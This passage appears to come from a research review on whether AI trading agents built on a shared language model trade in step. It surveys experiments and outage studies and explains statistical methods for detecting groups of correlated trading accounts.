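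In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) used AI agents to repeat an experiment that other researchers had run with 32 finance professionals in London. The agents ran on four models, the newest of which was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Traders act one at a time on an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each receives a private signal about the value, which is correct 70% of the time, and can also see the price and earlier trades. A trader can ignore the signal and imitate earlier buyers.

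The agents followed their private signals in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. The agents traded or stayed out regardless of the signal in 0% to 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals. When the agents traded regardless of the signal, they traded in the opposite direction to the earlier trades.

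This independence depends partly on the private signals, even when no agent imitates another. If two agents always follow signals that are each correct 70% of the time, they choose the same side with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Their correlation is then 0.16, so 100 such agents are equivalent to about six independent traders. If all 100 receive the same signal, as they might when a company publishes its results, they all choose the same side and are equivalent to one trader.

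Agents can also trade in the same direction because they ignore one another's trades. In nearly two-thirds of decisions, Hansen and Lee's agents valued the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, without considering what earlier trades implied. Such an agent will sell at any price above 70 and buy at any price below 30, whatever its signal. In one session the price fell to 15.52, and two agents chose to buy on either signal. In a large market, thousands of agents using this rule would all buy after a steep fall, which would look to an outsider like a coordinated move against the crowd.

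A shared mistake also makes agents trade in the same direction. When Hansen and Lee used red for a good signal and green for a bad one, the Claude 3.5 agents got every decision wrong, while Claude 3.7 handled the change. Claude 3.5 agents that received the same signal would all have made the same wrong trade.

Low imitation may also be a default that owners can change. When Hansen and Lee told the agents whenever following earlier traders would be profitable, the agents followed them in 47% of decisions in one version of the experiment. An owner who tunes an agent for profit could teach it to follow others, which would add to any agreement the shared model already produces.

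Apte's 2026 paper *Do LLM Trading Agents Herd?* comes closer to testing the effect of a shared model. According to Zhang, it is a stress test that replays market events to several instances of a language model with similar prompts and signals, then measures whether they herd. Replaying events lets a researcher give every agent the same news, which a live market doesn't allow, but high agreement could then come from either the news or the model. Running the same events through other models would show how much agreement the news produces by itself.

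### Different settings, similar trades

Owners rarely configure their agents identically, so anyone designing a detector also needs to know how much different settings reduce agreement between agents. Personas seem to reduce it little. Hansen and Lee told some agents to act as professional traders, others as robo-advisers and others as ordinary people moved by greed and fear. The results were "strikingly similar across personas", and the agents' explanations showed that they didn't take their assigned profiles into account.

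Mandates had a larger effect in Li and Bandyopadhyay's market, but mainly on whether agents traded. After the interpretive announcement of the share issue, Mistral agents told to preserve capital traded in none of their 51 decisions, while opportunistic agents traded in 26 of 41. Every Mistral agent that traded bought. Cautious instructions could therefore make the group of trading agents smaller and harder to detect without making its trades less one-sided. Explicit strategies, by contrast, can lead agents to trade in opposite directions.

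In *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*, Qiu and Han (2026) offer a theory of why differently configured agents might still trade alike. Their agents are mathematical models that don't use language. Each one turns market data into features, weighs them to forecast the next return, and uses the forecast to choose a position. Agents can differ in risk aversion and learning speed but still turn market data into much the same features.

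Risk aversion alone does surprisingly little to diversify their trades. Ignoring limits on position size, Qiu and Han's trading rule can be rearranged as

trade = (forecast − γ × σ² × current holding) / (γ × σ² + k)

where γ is the agent's risk aversion, σ² is the recent variance of returns and k is the cost of changing position. An agent with no holding buys if its forecast is positive, whatever its γ. Over time it settles at a holding of forecast / (γ × σ²), where it stops trading. If the variance then doubles and the forecast stays the same, the top of the fraction becomes minus the forecast. Every agent with a positive forecast sells, whether cautious or bold, and only the size of its sale depends on γ.

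Qiu and Han also distinguish between using similar features and making similar forecasts. Suppose two agents both track good news and falling prices, but one weights them 1 and −2 and the other 3 and −2. On a calm day with one unit of good news and no falling prices, their forecasts are 1 and 3. In a crash with no good news and five units of falling prices, both forecasts are −10. These agents would look more diverse in calm data than they are in a crash.

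The example depends on the agents giving falling prices the same weight. If the weights were −2 and +2, a crash would push the forecasts further apart. Qiu and Han prove only that similar features and similar weights together limit how much forecasts can differ on average. They hypothesize that disagreement shrinks under stress. To test this, they propose exposing two groups of agents to large shocks. In calm markets, forecasts would vary equally within each group, but features would vary more in one group than in the other.

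Zhang's record offers a little evidence to the contrary. The gap between Claude's and DeepSeek's shares of Buys widened from about 18 percentage points in calm markets to about 30 after a fall. But these are different models and may well respond to the market differently. A closer test would track several configurations of one model through a selloff.

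## Finding groups of accounts that trade alike

Some brokers may already have noticed AI trading agents acting together. In a June trade-press article, *Your Next Toxic Flow Might Be Artificial*, Koltsova (2026) described dealing desks that saw the same timing, order size and reaction to price across accounts with no apparent connection. This evidence is only anecdotal, as the article names no such broker and gives no data on the matching accounts. Its author also works in marketing.

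Koltsova's explanation is that agents do exactly the same thing every time. That fits a fixed program better than a language model, whose decisions don't reliably repeat even on identical inputs. Identical orders could also come from one owner with many accounts, or from a service that copies one trader's orders. Still, in the experiment by Fayaz and colleagues, five agents running on the same model bought the same stock at the same price in the same second without communicating. To explain such a pattern, a broker has to find the group first and then rule out the other causes.

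### From orders to groups

The analyst turns each account's trades into a series of signed numbers and removes the movement that all accounts share. The analyst then correlates the series with one another, links similar accounts into groups and tests the groups on later data.

Wang, Zhou and Guan (2011), in *Detecting Collusive Cliques in Futures Markets Based on Trading Behaviors*, used a version of this procedure on orders for copper, fuel oil and rubber at the Shanghai Futures Exchange over nine days in 2008. They counted buy orders as positive and sell orders as negative, and added up each account's orders within each minute. In their worked example, one account's totals in five separate minutes were 2, −3, 4, −3 and 0, and another's were 3, −2, 7, 0 and 2. The correlation between the two accounts is 0.96, even though each was idle in a minute when the other traded. They ignored minutes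 in which neither account placed an order, and dropped accounts active in fewer than 15 minutes of the day, which removed about 90% of accounts.

The method linked two accounts if their daily correlation was above 0.9 on at least two days. The linked accounts formed 18 groups, and the exchange's records and staff confirmed 17 of them as colluding. Most groups had members from the same company, family or neighbourhood, and in some groups one person controlled all the accounts. Nobody knows how many colluding groups the method missed.

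Wang and colleagues relied on a high threshold instead of removing shared movement. Agents with different owners will probably trade much less alike than accounts with one controller, so finding them requires a lower threshold, at which shared movement matters. The analyst can remove it by estimating how each account usually responds to the market's return, the stock's return and public news, and keeping only the trading that those responses don't explain.

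Whether accounts appear to trade alike can depend on how much shared information the analyst controls for. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, had 20 language models bid in simulated auctions, each under three prompts. After they controlled for two of the six facts that agents could see about each order, bids had an average correlation of 0.110 between agents on the same model and 0.023 between agents on different models. After they controlled for all six facts and their combinations, the figures were 0.053 and 0.0001. Shared information therefore explained the similarity between different models, but only about half of the similarity within a model. The study measured bids rather than trades, but its results suggest that the correlation due to a shared model may be small.

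Subtracting the average trade of all accounts is simpler, but it can understate a real group's trading and make inactive accounts look like a second group. Suppose half of the accounts buy one share each and the rest do nothing. The average is half a share, so after the subtraction the buyers appear to buy half a share each and the inactive accounts appear to sell half a share each.

### Fifty million pairs

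Ten thousand accounts form about 50 million pairs. Even if the accounts all trade independently, a test at the 1% level will flag about 500,000 pairs by chance.

In *Identification of clusters of investors from their real trading activity*, Tumminello, Lillo and colleagues (2011) studied 11,385 investors who traded Nokia shares between 1998 and 2003. They labelled each investor's day as mainly buying, mainly selling or balanced, and tested whether the labels of each pair of investors coincided more often than chance would explain. With nine combinations of labels per pair, this took about 583 million tests. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, lowered their threshold from 1% to about 1.7 in 100 billion.

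Two investors who each bought on 20 of the study's 1,300 days would share about 0.3 buying days on average if they traded independently. Three shared days would be significant in an ordinary 1% test, but the corrected test requires nine.

After this correction, 36,664 links among 3,118 investors remained. A less strict correction, which limits the expected share of false links to 1%, kept 330,404 links among 10,435 investors. In many of the clusters Tumminello and colleagues found, most members traded on the same days and often in the same direction. The researchers do not settle whether the cause was similar strategies, advice from the same analysts or direct contact.

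Strict corrections for multiple testing miss weak correlations between accounts. With 10,000 accounts and 250 daily observations, a pair needs a measured correlation of about 0.38 to pass a Bonferroni-corrected test at the 1% level. If 20 accounts have a true correlation of 0.3, about 16 of their 190 pairs should pass, which is probably enough to find the group. At a true correlation of 0.1, almost no pairs would pass.

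Testing the groups on later data is a second check that requires far fewer tests. An analyst might form 200 groups from trades in January to March and test them on trades in April to June. At the 1% level, about two groups would pass by chance. The analyst should leave a gap between the two periods, because metaorders that run from March into April could otherwise make a chance group look real. *Early-Buyer Groups and Fast-Wallet Teams on a Bonding-Curve Launchpad* (2026), a study of crypto accounts, recommends such a gap for time-ordered data.

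These calculations assume that unrelated accounts are uncorrelated, but in real markets they often are not. Xu and colleagues also studied 39 bidders in auctions for the right to assemble blocks of transactions on the Ethereum blockchain. After they removed pairs known to share an operator, the most similar 5% of pairs still had correlations above 0.81. Removing pairs that submitted bids at the same time lowered this figure to 0.50. More data reduced the sampling error but hardly changed the correlations. The threshold should therefore be based on correlations between ordinary accounts in the same market. Where no suitable accounts exist, an analyst can simulate them. For example, *Needles in a haystack* (2025) simulates uncoordinated insider trades to distinguish coordination from a shared response to volatility.

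### The largest eigenvalue

Pooling accounts makes weak agreement easier to detect. The analyst puts the correlations into a table with one row and one column per account, called the correlation matrix, and looks for the single pattern of trading that explains the most variation. This pattern is the matrix's leading eigenvector, which gives each account a weight. Its eigenvalue measures how much variation the pattern explains, in units of one account's variance. If N accounts all have pairwise correlation r, the largest eigenvalue is

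1 + (N − 1)r

For 80 accounts and r = 0.1, it is 8.9. Dividing 80 by 8.9 gives about nine, the effective number of independent traders.

Independent accounts also produce eigenvalues above 1 by chance. Over T periods, their largest eigenvalue should be close to

(1 + √(N/T))²

which is 2.5 for 80 accounts and 237 days. An eigenvalue of 8.9 would stand out clearly, although a correlation of 0.1 in any single pair would be only about one and a half standard errors from zero.

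*Random matrix approach to the dynamics of stock inventory variations* (Zhou, Mu and Kertész, 2012) applied this method to 15 stocks traded in Shenzhen in 2003, using about 80 of the most active investors in each. The average correlation between two investors was only 0.02, but the largest eigenvalue was well above the noise limit in every stock. The common pattern closely tracked the stock's return. About half of the individual investors tended to buy on days when the price fell and sell on days when it rose. *Trading characteristics of member firms on the Korea Exchange* (2020) also relates the main common pattern in firms' trades to returns. A large eigenvalue may therefore show only that many accounts react to the same price.

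A small group can be hard to detect among many accounts. With 10,000 accounts (N) and 250 days (T), a group is detectable only if the eigenvalue calculated from its members alone would exceed 1 + √(N/T), or about 7.3. That takes about 65 members at a correlation of r = 0.1, and about 120 at the 0.053 that Xu and colleagues measured. Comparing pairs of accounts works better for small groups whose members are very similar.

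Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues (2026), in *Penalize the Common Trade*, set out conditions under which the leading eigenvector identifies a crowded trade. Their matrix contains the returns of assets and not the trades of accounts, so the eigenvector is a combination of assets that the crowd may be selling. The crowd's selling must be uncorrelated with the ordinary shocks that move returns. The direction of the selling must also match one of the eigenvectors of ordinary returns, or the leading eigenvector will mix the two. Finally, the selling must make that direction's variance larger than any other's, by a gap g. If the error in estimating the matrix is at most δ, and δ is less than half of g, then

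sin(angle between estimated and true direction) ≤ 2δ / g

With a gap of 10 and an error of 1, the estimated direction is off by at most about 12 degrees. As the gap shrinks toward zero, the estimate can be off by almost any angle.

The same algebra works for a matrix of accounts, but the first condition is hard to meet because agents react to news that also moves other traders. Even an accurate estimate of the common direction doesn't show that AI caused it, since macroeconomic shocks can also produce a leading eigenvector. Benhamou and colleagues would require dated records of which models investors used, matched to their holdings or orders, before attributing it to AI. They would count two findings as evidence against AI as the cause: comparable investors without AI overlapping just as much, or the overlap disappearing after controlling for ordinary factors. Their own test used the prices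 of ten exchange-traded funds and had no such records.

### Estimating agreement from sums

Calculating 50 million correlations requires every account's trades in one place, and brokers can't freely share their clients' trades. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, shows how to estimate the average correlation from one total per day. For each account, the analyst takes the day's net purchases, subtracts the account's usual level and divides by its standard deviation, so that every series has a mean of zero and a variance of one. Adding these across N accounts gives S. Each account contributes 1 for its own variance and r for each other account, so

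mean of S² = N + N(N − 1)r

and the effective number of independent traders is

n = N² / (mean of S²)

With 2,000 accounts and r = 0.3, the mean of S² is 2,000 + 2,000 × 1,999 × 0.3 = 1,201,400. The effective number is 2,000² / 1,201,400, or about 3.3. If the accounts were independent, the mean of S² and the effective number would both be 2,000.

The estimate can be badly wrong when groups oppose each other. Suppose the 2,000 accounts consist of two groups of 1,000, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group and −0.3 between them. The groups' trades mostly cancel in the total, so the mean of S² is only 1,400 and the effective number is about 2,860, more than the number of accounts. Measured separately, each group has an effective number of 3.3. Li and Bandyopadhyay's simulated agents produced this kind of cancellation when one model's agents bought and another's sold.

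S also includes reactions to public news, so the analyst has to remove the shared movement from each account's trades before standardising them. Because the method gives one figure for a whole population, it can't identify the members of a hidden group. It suits populations that can be defined in advance, such as accounts that connect through an interface built for AI agents. Koltsova reports that the trading-software company Spotware opened such an interface in May 2026.

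### Adding the sums without revealing clients

Kohli proposes that each platform add up its clients' standardised trades and combine the sum with other platforms' sums through secure aggregation. This method hides each platform's sum with random numbers that cancel in the total. Suppose one platform's sum is 40 and another's is −10. They privately agree on a random number, say 900. The first adds it and reports 940, and the second subtracts it and reports −910. A supervisor can add the two reports to get 30 but can't recover either platform's sum.

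An exact total might still expose a client with an unusually large trade. The platforms therefore cap each client's contribution and add random noise to the total, so that the published figure would be almost as likely if any one client were missing. This guarantee is called differential privacy. The supervisor knows the variance of the noise and subtracts it from the mean of S². After T days, the relative standard error of the effective number is approximately

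√(2/T) × (1 + noise variance × n / N²)

The table applies this formula to 2,000 accounts over 750 days, with and without noise that has a standard deviation of 500.

| Pairwise correlation r | Effective number n | Standard error without noise | Standard error with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 5.2% | 6.2% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 5.2% | 12% |
| 0.01 | 95 | 5.2% | 36% |

Noise distorts the estimate most when agreement is weak, because S is then small. It matters less in large populations, since hiding one client takes the same amount of noise however many others there are. In Kohli's simulated market, with a strict privacy setting, noise changed the estimate by a median of 0.2% for 100,000 clients and 0.002% for 10 million. Data on real agents' trades don't yet exist on that scale.

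Time is a bigger constraint. The 750 trading days in the table are about three years, and most agents would probably change models in that time. With 60 days of data, the standard error is about 18% even without noise.

### Groups with other causes

When accounts trade almost identically, the first thing to suspect is that they have the same owner. In Xu and colleagues' blockchain auctions, pairs of bidding identities with the same operator had a median correlation of 0.91. A threshold of 0.80 caught 96% of these pairs and wrongly flagged about 5% of the others. But grouping identities at a higher threshold of 0.90 split one operator's five identities across groups and put two separate operators in the same group, so correlation alone is an unreliable guide to ownership.

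Ownership records are better evidence. In the US audit trail, accounts with the same customer identifier have the same holder, even if they are at different brokers. On a blockchain, a common source of money is a useful clue. *The Signal Credibility Index for Prediction Markets* (2026) recommends grouping accounts that received their first deposit from the same address, and excluding or giving less weight to addresses where an exchange holds many customers' money.

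It also recommends grouping accounts that trade in the same direction in more than half of the periods. An analyst looking for AI agents should skip that step, because it could group agents that have unrelated owners. Some cases will stay unresolved even with good clues. *ManiScope* (2026), a tool for investigating crypto manipulation, lets users adjust the groups because there is little confirmed information about who owns which accounts.

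In copy trading, a platform automatically repeats one trader's orders in the accounts of people who have chosen to follow that trader. The accounts have different owners, so copying can't be detected from ownership records, but it can often be detected from timing. The leader always trades first, and the followers trade after a short and fairly constant delay, often in proportion to their balances. Among agents that only share a model, any agent may trade first. The platform can confirm copying from its list of followers. If the leader is an AI agent, the whole group carries out one agent's decisions and should count as one trader in a measure of agreement.

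A shared broker algorithm makes customers' orders look alike after they have decided what to trade. If two customers buy the same stock on the same day, the algorithm may split each purchase into hundreds of small orders on the same schedule. Their trades then look highly correlated minute by minute, although the customers made the same decision only once. Comparing parent orders (the orders before they are split) removes this effect, as does grouping European orders by their investment-decision code.

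Index rebalancing is the easiest cause of similar trading to check. Funds that track an index buy the stocks that join it and sell those that leave, often near the close on the day of the change. Index providers announce the dates and stocks in advance, so the analyst can exclude those trades and see whether the accounts still trade alike.

A shared model is a more plausible explanation when the accounts have separate owners, no account consistently trades first, and their parent orders are similar on ordinary days. Some disagreement between the accounts is also consistent with a shared model. But the owners may all have bought the same ready-made agent, so that their accounts share its instructions and data as well as its model. Separating the model's effect from that of the instructions and data requires an event that affects only the model, such as an outage.

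### Agents that vary their timing or order size

Small differences in timing can hide a group. When Wang and colleagues compared two futures accounts, the correlation rose as they lengthened the time window from one second, and levelled off at about 60 seconds. Agents' trades may be further apart in time. Suppose two agents always make the same trade after a news report, but each waits a random time of up to ten minutes. They trade in the same minute a tenth of the time, so with one-minute windows their correlation is about 0.1. A ten-minute window that starts with the report would raise it to 1.

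Varying the order size has a milder effect. If two accounts always trade in the same direction at the same time, but each picks a random size between zero and some maximum, their correlation is 0.75. Wang and colleagues' method, which uses a threshold of 0.9, would miss the pair. Recording only the direction, as Tumminello and colleagues did, avoids this. It also prevents the opposite error, in which two accounts look alike because each placed one huge order in the same minute. The sizes are still worth keeping, because matching sizes can point to copy trading or a single owner.

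Randomness in the model's answers also weakens the pattern. When Xu and colleagues raised the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, from 0 to 1.4, the correlation between agents using the same model fell from 0.070 to about zero.

Owners could disguise their agents' trades by adding random delays and randomizing trade sizes. Wang and colleagues expected such disguises to be rare among human traders because disguising trades takes skill and money. Software supplies the skill inexpensively, but an agent that waits ten minutes to act on news will often get a worse price.

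## Separating a shared model from shared news

Accounts that trade alike may run on the same model, or they may only read the same news. Suppose two traders each decide independently, buying with probability 0.8 after good news and 0.2 after bad news. If good and bad news are equally common, the two agree 68% of the time, and their trades have a correlation of 0.36. On good-news days alone, the correlation is zero because the news was all they had in common.

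An analyst without a complete list of the news can try to isolate the model's effect in three ways. The simplest is to control for the news and returns that the analyst can measure. A stronger test compares accounts that use the model with similar accounts that use other models. The strongest test uses an event, such as an outage, that cuts off a model while the news continues.

### Controls and comparison groups

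Statistical controls can remove too little of the similarity between accounts' trades, or too much. If several accounts act on a rumour that the analyst hasn't recorded, their agreement will look like the effect of a shared model. If agents push up a price by buying, controlling for the return in the same minute removes part of the agreement that the analyst wants to measure. Controlling only for earlier returns avoids this.

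A less obvious mistake is to control for news using scores from the same language model that traders use. Suppose ChatGPT wrongly classifies a report of a factory closure as good news and its users buy. An analyst who controls for ChatGPT's score of the report will attribute the buying to the news, when the model's error caused it.

Accounts that share a model often trade in the same direction because they interpret a news report in the same way. The analyst should therefore subtract only other accounts' response to the same report. These comparison accounts should use different models but trade similar stocks at a similar speed, with similar holdings and instructions.

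Such accounts are hard to find because owners choose their tools. Sheng and colleagues compared hedge funds that adopted generative AI with funds that didn't, and found that adopters earned 3–5% more a year after adjusting for risk (2–4% in another version of the paper). Both versions attribute the extra return partly to the funds' AI talent, which could also have affected their trading in other ways. The result is about profit and gives little evidence of whether adopters bought the same stocks.

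### A worked difference-in-differences

An outage helps because the same accounts trade with and without the model. The numbers below are invented. The exposed accounts all use one provider, and the comparison accounts use others.

| Average pairwise correlation | Before the outage | During the outage | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed accounts | 0.12 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Comparison accounts | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

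The correlation attributed to the model is

(0.12 − 0.08) − (0.05 − 0.05) = 0.04

This calculation is called a difference-in-differences. Comparing the two groups only on ordinary days would have attributed 0.12 − 0.05 = 0.07 to the model. Of that gap, 0.03 persists while the model is offline, so it more likely comes from something else the exposed accounts share, such as their instructions. If the comparison group's correlation had also fallen, from 0.05 to 0.03, the analyst would attribute half of the exposed group's decline to quieter news and only the other half, 0.02, to the model.

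The method assumes that without the outage, both groups' correlations would have changed by the same amount. An analyst can check whether the correlations moved together on earlier days, but can't observe how they would have moved that day without the outage.

It also assumes that trading didn't cause the outage. A market crash could send so many users to a chatbot that it fails. *AIDA*, a registry of AI outages (Wu, 2026), lists overload as the reason for 19% of the disruptions with a stated cause, but 95% of providers' status reports give no cause.

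The comparison accounts must be unaffected by the outage, which is hard to ensure. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, has run on OpenAI's GPT-4, so its users may not be a valid comparison group for ChatGPT users. Comparison accounts may also have been selling to the exposed accounts before the outage, since every purchase is also a sale.

Another problem is that some accounts stop trading. Suppose each exposed account skips a third of its trades at random during the outage, and the analyst records each skipped trade as zero. The correlation then falls from 0.12 to 0.08 even if the remaining trades agree as often as before. The analyst should therefore also measure how often two accounts agree when both trade.

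A single 100-minute outage provides only 20 five-minute intervals. If the groups are large, the intervals are independent, and the analyst compares them with the same period on five earlier days, the estimate of 0.04 has a standard error of about 0.035. Twenty such outages would reduce the standard error to about 0.008.

### Twenty-one ChatGPT outages

The field evidence concerns people who use chatbots, not AI trading agents. In *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, Xiaoxue He (2026) asks whether access to ChatGPT makes retail investors trade more alike. The study covers 21 full outages during US trading hours in 2023 and 2024, which lasted from 16 to 390 minutes. It compares each five-minute interval of an outage with the same interval for the same stock on the previous five trading days. The sample contains 1.56 million such intervals for 2,340 stocks.

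The public trade record doesn't label retail trades, so Xiaoxue He inferred them from prices. US brokers often send retail orders to firms that execute them off-exchange at a fraction of a cent better than the best public quote. The method counts an off-exchange trade as a retail purchase if its price is 0.1 to 0.4 cents below a whole cent, such as $10.008, and as a retail sale if its price is 0.1 to 0.4 cents above one, such as $10.002. It excludes trades at whole cents or near half-cents. Trades by an individual's AI agent could also be counted as retail if the agent used an ordinary retail broker.

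During ChatGPT outages, retail volume fell by 5.6% and the number of retail trades fell by 6.3%. Both declines remained when Xiaoxue He excluded days with company news, days with major economic announcements, outages shorter than 30 minutes, or outages that began before 10:00. A placebo test that dated each outage one day earlier found smaller declines that were not statistically significant. This is good evidence that some retail investors relied on ChatGPT, but the evidence that it made them trade alike is weaker.

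Xiaoxue He measured common movement as the share of variation that a single pattern explains, using the same mathematics as the leading eigenvector of a group of accounts.

| Variation explained by the leading pattern | ChatGPT available | During outages | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns, within industries | 20.8% | 14.1% | Yes |
| Returns, whole market | 17.0% | 11.4% | Yes |
| Retail order imbalance, within industries | 2.5% | 1.5% | Yes |
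| Retail order imbalance, whole market | 3.2% | 3.0% | No |

The large changes are in returns, which reflect everyone's trading and all market-wide news. Returns may have moved together less on outage days because there was less market-wide news, and the study has no unexposed comparison group to rule this out. For the outage of 20 March 2023, the comparison days were 13, 14, 16 and 17 March, the week after Silicon Valley Bank failed, when news about banks was moving the whole market. Market-level volatility was also 27.5% lower during outages, a large drop to attribute to a 5.6% fall in retail volume.

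The placebo results add to the doubt because, on another measure of how closely stocks move together, the placebo change was more than half as large as the real one, although it wasn't significant. Repeating the placebo on hundreds of random dates, much as block reshuffling does for momentum trades, would show how often ordinary days differ this much.

In the most direct test, retail orders did not become less one-sided when ChatGPT was down. The absolute retail imbalance averaged 29% and rose by about half a percentage point during outages. The change was not significant, and the imbalance should have fallen if ChatGPT had been making orders more one-sided.

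During outages, the imbalance varied about 1% more than usual from one interval to the next. Xiaoxue He takes this as a sign that ChatGPT had been coordinating trades. That could be right if its users tend to keep buying, or keep selling, for hours. But in general, the more a group's members agree, the more widely its imbalance swings. Fewer trades also make an imbalance noisier. If the trades were independent, 6.3% fewer would raise its standard deviation by about 3%. Real trades are less independent, so the effect would be smaller, but it could still account for much of the 1%.

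Three measures of disagreement about individual stocks also rose. All three are calculated from trading volume, which the outages changed directly, so the increases are not conclusive.

### Better pricing or overreaction?

Researchers largely agree on what happened during ChatGPT outages but disagree about why. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, found that trading volume, short-run price impact and return variance fell. Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market* reports that their study covered eight major outages between February and August 2023, and that trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange dropped by about 6%. The effect was stronger for companies with news just before or during an outage, and for companies whose institutional owners trade often, so the investors using ChatGPT were probably not all retail investors. An earlier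 version, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024), also found a narrower gap between the best buying and selling prices.

Cheng, Lin and Zhao conclude that ChatGPT helps investors trade on information. When well-informed investors trade less, as in an outage, market makers lose less to them and can offer everyone else better prices. Xiaoxue He also finds lower price impact, narrower bid-ask spreads and lower volatility during outages, but concludes that ChatGPT normally causes investors to overreact. In that account, retail investors usually help the market by buying after prices fall and selling after they rise, and ChatGPT leads them to do this less.

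Later price movements should help to separate these explanations, because a price change should last if traders have good information and reverse if they overreact. Xiaoxue He found that when retail investors were net sellers, prices tended to fall for about 15 minutes and then recover over three to five days. This reversal was weaker during outages, as the overreaction account predicts.

However, most of those differences were significant only at the 10% level. At five days, the outage effect was not significant, while the placebo test produced a larger effect that was significant at the 10% level. There was no reversal after net buying. Cheng, Lin and Zhao used the fall in each company's volume during outages to estimate how much AI-assisted trading the company attracts. They report that such trading makes prices more informative in the long run.

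Jiawei Wang's *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* (2026) uses variance ratios, which compare price movements over longer and shorter periods. One example is

variance of ten-minute returns / (2 × variance of five-minute returns)

A variance ratio of 1 means that returns in one five-minute interval are uncorrelated with returns in the next. Price moves tend to continue when the ratio is above 1, as when prices absorb news slowly, and to reverse when it is below 1, as after an overreaction. Wang found that variance ratios rose during ChatGPT outages and concluded that price discovery is slower without ChatGPT. That follows if the ratio is usually at or above 1. If it is usually below 1, a small rise would mean less overreaction, which would support Xiaoxue He.

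In Wang's theory, as more investors use language models, their orders contain more information but their mistakes also become more correlated, so wider use can bring both benefits and harm. In the data, the companies most exposed to ChatGPT had the largest gains in market efficiency after its launch, and the gains peaked about 10.5 months later, around mid-October 2023. All eight outages in the study by Cheng, Lin and Zhao came before that date, but so did 14 of the 21 outages in Xiaoxue He's study, so the difference in period can explain only part of the disagreement.

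Ecker, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence*, had records of users' interactions with an AI platform, which the outage studies lack. They found that greater use of generative AI was associated with better-informed trading and lower liquidity. Both accounts may therefore be partly right, although Ecker, Li and colleagues show only an association and do not rely on an event that changed access to AI.

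CXO Advisory's *AIs Changing Markets?* describes a study that compared US stocks before and after ChatGPT's launch, using data from November 2021 to November 2023. After the launch, companies with plenty of public information had higher trading volume, lower volatility and better liquidity, while other companies changed little. The outage studies suggest the opposite effect on volatility and liquidity. The launch comparison is weaker evidence because the market also recovered in 2023 after a bad year. Companies with little public information provide a comparison group, but a recovery may affect them differently from companies with plenty of it.

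A ban lasts longer than an outage, and other countries can serve as a comparison. In research that Xiaoxue He reviews, Even-Tov and colleagues studied Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT and found that it increased the correlation across investors' holdings. This measure probably concerns how closely the stocks in one person's portfolio move together. If so, the ban made people diversify less, but the result doesn't show whether different people's trades became more or less similar, so it doesn't contradict the idea that ChatGPT makes investors alike.

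### Which provider?

Outages at different companies can show whose customers are responsible for an effect. In *Retail trader sophistication and stock market quality*, Eaton, Green and colleagues (2022) compared outages at Robinhood, a broker that caters to inexperienced investors, with outages at traditional retail brokers. In stocks popular with retail investors, Robinhood outages were associated with smaller order imbalances, better liquidity and lower volatility. Outages at the traditional brokers had the opposite associations. General market news is unlikely to explain this difference, because the news would have to differ depending on which broker had the outage.

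An analyst could do the same for model providers. Suppose the correlation within a hidden group falls, relative to a comparison group, in 16 of 20 OpenAI outages. If falls and rises were equally likely, at least 16 falls would occur about 0.6% of the time. Testing four providers raises the chance of a false match to about 2.4%. The result would be more convincing if outages at the other three providers didn't affect the group's relative correlation.

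Data for such tests have improved. Xiaoxue He also tried to study Claude and Gemini outages, but found no complete and reliable public history for either. Wu has since combined status pages, archived copies and other reports into a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 providers from January 2025 to October 2026. It includes 175 disruptions at OpenAI and 303 at Anthropic that affected developers and lasted between an hour and a day. If OpenAI's 887 hours of disruption were spread evenly over the week, about 170 would fall during US stock trading, compared with 35 hours in Xiaoxue He's sample. But many of these disruptions were probably partial and would have a weaker effect than a full outage.

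With account-level data, an analyst could run a simpler test by looking for accounts that stop trading whenever one provider fails. If an account normally trades in 80% of hours, and its activity in each hour is independent, the chance that it would make no trades during ten outage hours is about one in ten million. The analyst could use these gaps in trading to group accounts by provider, then measure how often each group trades in the same direction on ordinary days. This test would find only agents with no backup model. It would also need to exclude cloud failures, which can stop brokers and data feeds too. Wu attributes 27% of disruptions with a stated cause to cloud services that the AI provider depended on.

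Outages at several providers at once can help with the problem of switching, because users who could move to Claude or Gemini if only ChatGPT failed have fewer alternatives when several services fail together. According to LeCompte (2026), Lu, Xu and Vulicevic studied outages at these three providers from March 2023 to November 2025 in *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?*, distinguishing severe outages at one provider from outages at more than one. They measured how stock prices reacted to news on a daily scale, so an analyst looking for same-direction trading would have to measure order imbalance instead.

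Models from different providers also interpret news differently enough to leave a recognizable pattern. Cheng, Hu and Li (2026), in *When Machines Disagree*, gave the same headlines to models from six providers and asked how each would affect the company's stock. The spread between providers was 12% to 39% of the average answer, depending on the question. One headline was about the cinema chain AMC selling its stake in a Saudi joint venture and switching to licensing. The OpenAI and Google models rated this bad for the next day's price, and the other four rated it good.

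Headlines like that help an analyst identify which model a group of accounts may be using. If the accounts repeatedly sell when only one provider's model gives a negative rating, that model is a candidate. In actual trading, Cheng, Hu and Li found that disagreement between models went with more retail buying and more retail selling, but had little effect on the retail imbalance. That would make sense if users of different models took opposite sides and their trades cancelled out. Stocks on which the models disagreed also tended to earn lower returns later. This relationship was 67% weaker during ChatGPT outages, so the disagreement seems to matter partly because people use the models.

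An update to a model could provide an even more specific test. An analyst would give the old and new versions the same 200 headlines and might find that they disagree on 30. If a group of accounts uses the model, then after the update the accounts should trade differently on news resembling those 30 headlines and as before on the rest. A shift in market sentiment would produce the same pattern only if it changed trading on the same kinds of news.

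A model update might not change the correlation within the group, because every agent could switch from buying to selling at the same time. The analyst therefore has to track the direction of trades as well as agreement among the agents. If some owners kept the old version for a few weeks, their accounts would serve as a comparison group with the same provider. The analyst can date an unannounced change only by querying the model regularly.

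### The model or the documents it retrieves?

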